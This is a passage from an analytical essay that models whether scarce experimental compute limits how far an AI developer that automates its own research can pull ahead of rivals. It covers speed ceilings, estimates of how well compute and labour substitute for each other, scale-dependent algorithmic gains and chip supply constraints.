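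The gap can also approach its bound quickly. Suppose both developers start level, research already runs at a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace, r is 3, and the leader has three times as much experimental compute. If efficiency was tripling every year before automation (a growth rate of ln 3), the ratio reaches about 13 after one year and 20 after three.

The calendar lag keeps growing while the ratio settles. The follower takes three years to do the research the leader did in one, so it is two years behind after three years and four years behind after six. The ratio still settles because progress is slowing for both, so each year of it corresponds to a smaller multiple.

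Real stocks of chips are growing, but the formula still holds if both developers' stocks grow at the same rate. In that case efficiency settles into steady growth at r times the growth rate of the chips, and the leader's larger stock determines how much higher its level is. This is a general property of growth models in which ideas get harder to find. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds the same in a model of a whole economy, where population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and the intensity of research mainly affect levels. (It also finds that the innovation process can become unstable and cycle under stronger conditions, so a smooth approach to the long run is not guaranteed.)

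The calendar lag also settles when the stocks are growing. Whatever r is, the lag equals the time the follower's experimental compute takes to grow to the leader's current amount. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both developers' experimental compute grew at that rate, a leader with three times the follower's experimental compute would stay about 11 months ahead. That lag would correspond to a gap ratio of 3 if r were 1 and 27 if r were 3.

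Even when the gap is bounded, it can grow larger with a σ of 1 than with a σ below 1. If r is 1.5 and the weights are equal, r times AI labour's share is 0.75, so growth slows down and the gap is bounded. But more AI labour always keeps helping, and the leader's better algorithms keep supplying more of it. Three times the experimental compute therefore leads to a ratio of 27, compared with 5.2 for the same r when σ is below 1.

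### Six months alone at the ceiling

When two developers are equally equipped, most of the danger comes during the period when the leader has automated its research and the follower hasn't. They are on different paths during that period, and the leader may be progressing many times as fast as the follower.

Suppose two developers are level when one of them automates all its research, and the other follows six months later. Let r and λ both equal 1. Then β and the term A^(1−β) also equal 1, so constant research effort raises efficiency by the same amount every month. Both developers begin the six months with an efficiency of 1, growing at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10, a year. All inputs other than the leader's AI labour stay fixed. Assume also that automation takes the leader to its ceiling immediately, which gives the largest gap the ceiling allows.

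The follower's efficiency after half a year is

1 + 1.10 × 0.5 = 1.55

With a ceiling of 5.7, the leader's is

1 + 1.10 × 5.7 × 0.5 = 4.1

The gap ratio is 4.1 divided by 1.55, or about 2.7. The table repeats this calculation for three ceilings and extends it to the period after the follower also automates and reaches the ceiling.

| Speed ceiling | Leader's efficiency after 6 months | Ratio when the follower automates | Ratio 6 months later | Ratio 12 months later | Calendar lag from then on |
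|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 months |
| 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.9 months |
| 32 | 18.6 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.8 months |

The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's peaks when the follower automates. From then on, both developers add the same amount of efficiency each month, so the difference between them stays fixed and the ratio falls as both levels rise. With a ceiling of 32, the ratio falls from 12 to 1.9 in half a year.

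The calendar lag does not fall, because the follower runs at the leader's speed and started later. The lag is slightly less than six months, since the follower's ordinary research during the leader's six months covered some of the same ground. With a ceiling of 5.7, the follower covered in those six months what the leader covered in just over one, which leaves a lag of 4.9 months. An observer who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was making no progress, even though the lead measured as a ratio was disappearing.

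Gan also uses catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. In this example, once both developers are at the ceiling, catch-up time equals the calendar lag. The follower would need 4.9 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

The peak ratios are easier to judge as benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If algorithmic efficiency raises scores in the same way, the peaks of 1.4, 2.7 and 12 correspond to leads of about 2, 6 and 16 points at equal training compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the 2-point lead under a ceiling of 2 would equal about two minor releases. The 16-point lead under a ceiling of 32 would be brief, but it would match what Claude models had gained since early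 2025.

#### How much the example depends on its inputs

The leader would probably not reach its ceiling at once, and this delay lowers the peak ratio most where the ceiling is high. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Suppose the leader starts with that amount, which then grows along with its efficiency. At a σ of 0.71, where the ceiling is 5.7, the peak ratio is 2.4, compared with 2.7 if the leader reached its ceiling at once. At a σ of 0.83, where the ceiling is 32, research starts at 10 times the old pace and reaches about 15 times by the end of the six months, so the peak is 5.3 instead of 12. At a σ of 1 there is no ceiling, and the same start produces a peak of 55.

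Forethought guesses that the initial speed-up from automation is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. This guess is based on small surveys of researchers, estimates of the gains from particular improvements, and a simple model of research. With a constant speed-up of 8, the peak ratio in the six-month example is 3.5.

The fixed inputs make less difference. If both developers' inputs grew fast enough for the follower to triple its efficiency in a year, the peaks would be about 1.4, 3.0 and 14.

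If the return to research, r, rises to 3 and everything else stays as in the table, the peaks increase to 1.5, 5.1 and about 195. The lowest ceiling still keeps the lead small, but the highest barely limits it. A speed ceiling limits how much research the leader can do in six months, and r determines how much that research improves efficiency, so neither number alone is enough to estimate the lead. Later sections compare outcomes for many combinations of the two.

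A longer head start also raises the peak, up to a limit. If the follower never automated, the ratio would approach the speed ceiling raised to the power r, which equals the ceiling when r is 1. After six months the leader is nearly halfway to a ceiling of 5.7 and just over a third of the way to a ceiling of 32.

The example puts the follower at an unrealistic disadvantage by assuming it gets no help from AI until the day it automates everything. In practice, both developers would automate in stages, as in Tadepalli's model, and the follower's weaker AI would already be speeding up its work. The jump between the two paths would be smaller and more gradual.

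### Assumptions that carry the result

Several assumptions turn the speed ceiling into a bounded gap, and they do not all err in the same direction.

Both developers have the same σ, weights and return to research, and they learn equally much from an experiment. If the leader's research methods instead let it learn twice as much from each chip, the effect is the same as doubling its experimental compute, and the long-run ratio is 2^r even when both developers have equally many chips. The follower therefore converges to parity only if it eventually discovers equally good methods and obtains equally many chips.

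These calculations assume that the follower neither steals nor learns anything from the leader. If diffusion is strong, the calculated gaps are too wide. In Gan's calibration, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The bound assumes that the leader does not spend the money it earns from a temporary lead on the scarce input. If it buys more experimental compute with that money, E leader/E follower rises, and so does the bound. Sytsma finds that such reinvestment can make a lead compound even when AI does not speed up AI research.

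Ideas get harder to find, so β is above zero. If β were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier, and progress would accelerate even if research effort stayed at its ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* shows that when σ is below 1, software alone could produce explosive growth only if β were negative. The paper argues that this is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

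The most contestable assumption is that the effective supply of experimental compute stays fixed. If better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs as fast as they make AI researchers more productive, research effort rises in proportion to A and σ no longer matters. The condition for the gap to widen then changes from s > 1/r to r > 1. With an r of 2.4, as Forethought's median values imply, the gap could keep widening at least until software approached its own limits. With an r of 1, the ratio between equally equipped developers would stay constant.

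If sceptics are right that only near-frontier experiments are informative, E stays fixed and the bound holds. So whether scarce chips bound a lead depends heavily on how large an experiment must be for researchers to trust its result.

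## Experiments as a limit: what has been measured

AI researchers usually cannot predict whether a change to a model will help, so they test it on models much smaller than the one they want to build. Such a test is useful only if its result carries over to larger models.

The most valuable innovations may be the hardest to judge this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two innovations account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more compute as training runs grow. One was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same research for an estimate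 that algorithms for pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over six years, those rates compound to gains of about 11-fold and 240-fold.

Many useful ideas have nevertheless come from small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed hardly any, because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran properly on many chips. The transformer's inventors trained all their test models on one machine with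 eight chips. That was enough to discover the design, but they could not tell from small models how large its advantage would become.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that ideas hold at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so the compute used in the published experiments shrank by a third to a half each year relative to that of the largest models. This counts against the view that only near-frontier experiments are informative. But developers may have needed near-frontier runs before they trusted those ideas in an expensive final run.

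### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. It reconstructed the company's spending from investor documents that journalists had seen. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and another $1.8 billion on running its models. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs cost roughly $500 million in total. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

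The 90% figure is an upper limit on experiments in the strict sense, because it also covers synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments' share of the calculations performed is probably lower than their share of spending.

OpenAI is not unusual in spending only a minority of its research compute budget on final training runs. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model. MiniMax spent $141 million in total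 and Z.ai $216 million, a small fraction of OpenAI's budget. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas work should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs, but three companies are too few to tell whether this happens.

Total budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute was about $9 billion in 2025. It puts OpenAI's commitment for all compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the total for 2025. Neither figure shows how much went to experiments.

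If a developer divides its budget well, these shares reveal the weight w on experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is mostly experiments, w is around two-thirds. Some OpenAI researchers would have given up either 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep their AI agents. If the two losses would hurt equally, w is about 0.6, almost regardless of σ.

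Forethought's simulations use a weight, w, of a half. Raising it to two-thirds reverses their result. AI labour's share falls from a half to a third, so multiplying it by Forethought's median return to research of 2.4 gives 0.8 instead of 1.2. Growth then slows down, and the gap between equally equipped developers shrinks. However, budgets are an imperfect guide to w, because a company that cannot hire good researchers fast enough will spend less on them than their value would justify.

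### Estimating σ from what companies buy

σ depends on how companies respond when prices change, so it can't be estimated from shares of spending at one moment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at that response in four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should have bought much more compute per researcher, while one that can't should have raised that ratio only a little and spent a shrinking share of its budget on compute.

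For a company that minimises its costs, the CES function gives

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. If wages rise tenfold relative to compute, compute per employee rises about 3-fold at a σ of 0.5, 10-fold at 1 and 100-fold at 2.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a commercial database and included staff who do no research. Wages came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. They used cloud rental rates as the price of compute. Since no company publishes a history of its research compute, they assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

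They also tried a version in which the scarce input is the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run, meaning its research compute divided by its training compute. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many, but this does not affect the estimate as long as the factor stays constant. The equation becomes

ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

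When σ is near zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of frontier-size experiments, so compute per employee has to grow in step with the largest models.

The table gives their estimates of σ, with standard errors in brackets. Except in the last row, the errors allow for guesswork in the data.

| Sample or method | All research compute | Frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
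| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Without the allowance for guesswork, the errors on the main estimates are 0.34 and 0.18. Companies whose researchers become more productive may both pay them more and give them more compute, which would look like a response to prices. To address this, the last row uses only the part of each company's wages that general pay for skilled workers in the area can predict.

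A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval reaches about 0.7, which would allow research to go more than five times as fast if thinking and experiments had equal weights. The interval around 2.58 runs from 1.3 to 3.9, but the estimate from 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1. The data cover only four companies, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest.

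### Why the two estimates diverge

Both versions start from the fact that companies spent a shrinking share of their money on wages and a growing share on compute. Measured per calculation, compute became cheaper, and buyers shift their spending this way when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. A frontier-size experiment, however, became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments as the price rose, so they probably cannot do without them.

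If counting all research compute were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not change the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu note that it changes the estimate a great deal, which seems to favour counting frontier-size experiments. But this is weak evidence, because they set research compute to a third of training compute in every year. Training compute would therefore explain most of the variation in compute per employee whichever version was true. The same assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the real ratio has changed a lot, the frontier-size estimate "could be badly wrong".

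Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside its final runs as inside them in 2024, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. An error of the same size in every year would not bias the estimates of σ, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But if the share of compute that developers devote to experiments has gradually risen or fallen, both estimates are biased. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether it has.

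If the higher estimate of σ, 2.58, is right, a leader with abundant AI labour faces no ceiling on research speed, and its gap over an equally equipped follower can eventually widen without limit if the return to research exceeds 1. If σ is instead zero, as the lower estimate has it, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments, so automation gives the leader no advantage. The zero estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice the historical rate, and with its tentative view that AI assistance explained most of the acceleration.

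### Do better algorithms stretch experimental compute?

The correction in the table's "adjusted price" row matters more than any other. If better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, the price of a useful calculation has fallen faster than rental rates have. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, the estimate of σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which means companies increased their compute per employee by slightly less than the fall in the effective price of compute would imply at a σ of 1.

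With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would by itself cap speed at roughly 300 times today's pace. The 95% interval allows anything from a ceiling of about 4 times today's pace to no ceiling. But under the assumption behind the correction, the ceiling itself can rise. If better algorithms increase effective experimental compute in full proportion, the ceiling rises as fast as algorithms improve. σ then no longer matters, and acceleration depends only on the return to research.

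The correction makes no difference if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest model. Doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles what the research chips can do, but it also doubles the effective size of the largest model and therefore of each experiment, so the developer can run no more experiments than before. A developer could avoid this for a while by aiming at a fixed level of capability and reducing the compute needed to train models of that level. It would then have very efficient algorithms, and many more AI researchers running on the same chips, before it tried to build anything more capable.

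The truth may lie between full stretching and none. Let κ measure how much of each gain in algorithmic efficiency reaches experiments, so that when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run 2^κ times as many useful experiments. κ is 1 if experiments benefit fully and 0 if they don't benefit at all. Thinking still grows in proportion to efficiency. Putting this into the growth law from the previous section gives the condition for growth to keep speeding up once thinking is abundant:

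- If σ is below 1, r × κ must exceed 1. The input that grows more slowly sets the pace.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (w × κ + 1 − w) must exceed 1. The growth of the two inputs is averaged using their weights.
- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, and κ doesn't matter.

The middle case is equivalent to a simpler model that some forecasters prefer, which drops the CES function and multiplies powers of effective compute and effective labour. Its advantage is its focus on how accumulated ideas make fixed chips more productive over time, whereas σ describes how inputs combine at a single moment. But the simpler model assumes there is no speed ceiling, so it cannot be used to test whether one exists.

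With a return to research (r) of 2.4 and σ below 1, growth keeps speeding up only if κ, the degree of stretching, exceeds 0.42. If r is 1, even full stretching isn't enough. Even when the gap stays bounded, partial stretching widens it. The long-run gap ratio becomes the ratio of the two developers' experimental compute raised to the power r/(1 − rκ), instead of r. For example, if r is 1, κ is 0.5 and the leader has three times the trailing developer's experimental compute, the gap ratio is 9, compared with 3 if κ is zero.

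Nobody has measured κ directly, but the different rates of algorithmic progress at small and large scale allow a rough guess. If the compute needed for small experiments falls by a factor of 1.5 in a year in which frontier efficiency rises 2.5-fold, κ is about 0.44, just above the threshold for a return of 2.4. This assumes that small experiments remain informative, which is the main point in dispute. Experiments also consist largely of training models, whereas running AI researchers means running finished models, and an improvement in one may not carry over fully to the other.

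### The argument from manufacturing

Before Whitfill and Wu, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI claimed that a software-driven explosion would fizzle out, using a σ of 0.7 from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval of labour and capital in American manufacturing. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought, in reply, understood that economists' estimates of ρ ranged from −1.2 to −0.15. If the inputs are weighted equally, these estimates imply maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

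Forethought considers such figures a weak guide to AI, partly because many of the ways AI researchers can save compute have no equivalent in factories. A washing machine maker has no obvious counterpart to running a smaller experiment, and would gain much less from optimising each step.

It also questions the assumption that research can advance only as fast as its most constrained part. A developer may need just one route to better AI that uses little compute. It could extrapolate from small runs, build better software around existing models, or use models to generate data for their successors. Each route has its own σ, and the developer can choose the route with the most favourable one.

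Such a route may yield only limited gains, however. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, where total compute is the sum of what each uses and AI helps to improve only one. If each uses half of the compute, improving one can at most double overall efficiency. Some routes also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could then produce a burst of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out.

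#### What past growth in compute implies

The history of AI is hard to reconcile with the view that raw compute and researchers are poor substitutes. At four- to fivefold a year, training compute grows at least a millionfold in a decade, and the number of researchers has grown far less. If compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold and ρ were −0.4, the ratio of compute spending to salaries should have fallen to about a fortieth of its old level, because compute would have become so abundant that more of it hardly helped. Instead, developers spend most of their research money on compute. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 reflects the same pattern.

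Defenders of a tight limit can reply that the scarce input is frontier-size experiments, which have not become abundant. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold, the number of frontier-size runs those chips could support falls by about a quarter each year. Developers would have to spend heavily on compute just to prevent a worse shortage. This explains their compute budgets, but it does not answer Forethought's objection that algorithmic progress did not slow down.

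Another objection to a speed ceiling assumes that extra thinking would have to stop helping suddenly, which a ceiling does not require. The objection is that a company with OpenAI's chips and staff who think at a tenth of the speed would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, so it would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking stopped helping at exactly the level that today's researchers provide. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the thinking slows research to a quarter of its present pace, while ten times the thinking makes it 2.4 times as fast. The function assumes that thinking and experiments are about equally valuable today, which seems reasonable because developers pay very high salaries and researchers still ask for more chips.

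Experiments also take time, which limits research even if chips are plentiful. When each test depends on the result of the previous one, a developer has to wait for each run to finish, no matter how much thinking it can do. More chips would help only if they shortened each run, because running more tests in parallel would not remove the wait.

### Trials that could settle the question

Without a reliable measurement, modellers choose an assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets σ between labour and compute to 1, as Forethought's simulations do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so extra researchers have no effect by themselves. In that model, slower compute growth therefore causes a proportional slowdown in the growth of AI's time horizon, the length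 of the tasks it can complete. Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute. Differences between forecasts may therefore reflect these assumptions as much as any evidence about AI.

In their September 2026 review, Cunningham and colleagues list only one estimate of σ for AI research, from a study by Whitfill and Wu, and call its findings inconclusive. They would like developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Because such trials are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour.

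Their cheapest proposal is a survey asking managers to estimate how much faster their team would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the speed-up from doubling both is larger than the product of the two separate speed-ups, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements; if it is smaller, σ is above 1.

Doubling the researchers would speed up research almost as much at a σ of 0.5 as at a σ of 1, so few managers could guess accurately enough to tell the two apart. A hundredfold increase in thinking would make the difference clear, because with equal weights, research would go about five times as fast at a σ of 1 as at a σ of 0.5. A company might be able to give a team a hundred times as much AI labour, though not a hundred times as many people. The result would still depend on whether the extra AI systems could do the parts of the work that currently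 need people.

Some of the measurements for such a trial already exist on a small scale. METR (2026) used records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, to estimate what improvements cost. Each additional 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR wanted to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents, counting the agents' running costs, the compute for experiments and human labour. To estimate σ, researchers would also have to vary labour and compute separately.

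A contest with small models cannot show whether its winning ideas work in large ones. A developer could test this by taking ideas it has tried on small models, including some that failed, and retrying them all at successively larger sizes. If the ideas' ranking on small models held at larger sizes, developers could rely on small experiments, and scarce chips would hold back a leader less. Only companies with frontier-scale computing power can run the largest of these tests. They may already have some of the results, since they run experiments before each final training run to reduce the risk of failure.

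## Training compute and chip production

An idea that works in experiments makes AI more capable only when a developer trains a model with it. The gap ratios calculated so far assume that algorithmic efficiency and training compute multiply, so better algorithms help by the same factor in training runs of any size. But if the best algorithms help only in very large runs, a leader could discover far better ones and still lack the chips to benefit from them.

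### Gains that depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated which inventions produced that gain by replacing modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although the separate savings multiply to 21.7. The improvements partly overlap, so multiplying published gains exaggerates progress.

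The researchers then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how each design improved with compute. Early and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that refinements since 2017 reduce the compute needed by a constant factor at any scale. LSTMs improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2017 training runs, an LSTM would need an estimated 77 times or so as much.

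The researchers extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than the frontier models of 2023. At 2023 scale, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of only 2.6. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain, but a reanalysis cited in the study suggests that the earlier estimate was about ten times too high.

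If this account is right, a single invention can look like years of steady progress. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it, without any further invention. The study concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large compute budgets more than those with small ones. A follower that copies the leader's best algorithm but has only enough compute for smaller runs benefits less from it than the leader does.

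Past progress may therefore overstate what a developer could achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier. At 4.1-fold a year, compute grows only 1.4-fold in three months, so added scale contributes little to the measured gain. Over six years, compute grows nearly 5,000-fold and can contribute a great deal. Davidson's argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it. The argument also does not apply to estimates that span a decade, such as the 22,000-fold one.

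### When algorithms outrun compute

Researchers usually model capability, C, as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T:

C = A·T

To show how badly this could mislead, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T)·T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. As long as A is below T, the two equations agree, and doubling A doubles capability. Once A exceeds T, further algorithmic progress adds nothing, and capability stays at T² until the developer gets more training compute. (A is best read here as the quality of the algorithms, since beyond that point they no longer reduce the compute that a given capability requires.)

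Suppose a developer starts with A and T both at 10, so its capability is 100. AI researchers then improve its algorithms a hundredfold. Capability rises to 10,000 under the usual equation and stays at 100 under the alternative. If the developer now triples its training compute, capability under the alternative rises ninefold, to 900, because the extra chips also let it use more of the algorithmic progress.

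The alternative also changes how valuable each kind of lead is. The table compares the leader's capability with the follower's. For the alternative, it assumes that both have better algorithms than they have the chips to exploit.

| Leader's advantage | Ratio if C = A·T | Ratio if C = min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|
| 27 times the algorithmic efficiency | 27 | 1 |
| 3 times the training compute | 3 | 9 |
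| Both | 81 | 9 |

In this extreme case, a lead in algorithms gives a developer no advantage, while a lead in chips counts twice. Scarce training compute would also slow the feedback loop, because the AI systems doing the research would stop getting smarter, although better software might still let the developer run more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for why past gains depended on scale. Developers expected to train ever larger models, so they looked for algorithms that work well in large models and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. A developer that could not get more chips would have reason to look for those, as would an AI system told to improve itself on the chips it had. Economists call this directed technical change, and it could make rapid self-improvement possible without larger training runs.

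Academic laboratories already work under such a constraint, yet algorithms have improved more slowly at small scale than at the frontier. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but a leader with automated research could apply far more thinking to the problem than academics ever have.

### How much compute the frontier needs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

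A training run of 10²⁶ operations is modest by industry standards. Running at 40% of peak speed, 30,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, can complete it in a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, roughly what the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed spending on all its research compute.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both still regard compute as essential, and Kaplan calls it perhaps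 the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training on tasks with a score) all need large amounts of it.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If so, the very top of the frontier still depends on larger training runs. The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the compute to a later stage of training.

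Kaplan's article also gives evidence that capability can rise without better pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical pretraining losses, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss than o3 but scored only 137. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, which was a new way to use compute to raise capability. This is what one would expect if developers can work around a shortage of one kind of training.

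*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Broader capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the faster fall came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

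Kaplan's account is compatible with the evidence on scale. The transformer's advantage may have appeared only in large runs, and runs of around 10²⁶ operations may now be large enough for most new ideas to show a benefit. In the extreme equation, A does not seem to have overtaken T yet, but it could if AI researchers improve algorithms much faster than developers add chips.

For now, compute seems to matter more for research than for any single training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but accounting for the extra compute reduces that share to less than half. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples effective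 labour and the company quadruples research compute to match, progress is four times as fast, with a factor of 2.1 from labour and 1.9 from compute. Without the extra chips, Anthropic would have had only the 2.1-fold speedup from labour.

### From chip design to electricity

Developers depend on a long supply chain for more compute. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips. Manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them in factories called fabs, using machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. The chips then need a data centre and a power supply. If one part of the chain is full, spare capacity in another part doesn't increase the supply of compute.

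Fabs take the longest to build. Forethought estimates that building one takes years, and that bringing a new chip technology into existing fabs and producing a stock of chips takes many months. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Data centres can take much less time. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it started with an existing factory building and relied partly on portable gas turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection.

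Local opposition can also stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years.

In January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the new capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would have passed 35 million H100 equivalents by December and, without more efficient chips,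 would need about 24 gigawatts.

This is slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth used in earlier calculations. If both developers' stocks grew at the worldwide rate, a leader with three times the follower's experimental compute would stay about 14 months ahead instead of 11. The long-run gap ratio would not change, because each month of lag would correspond to less progress.

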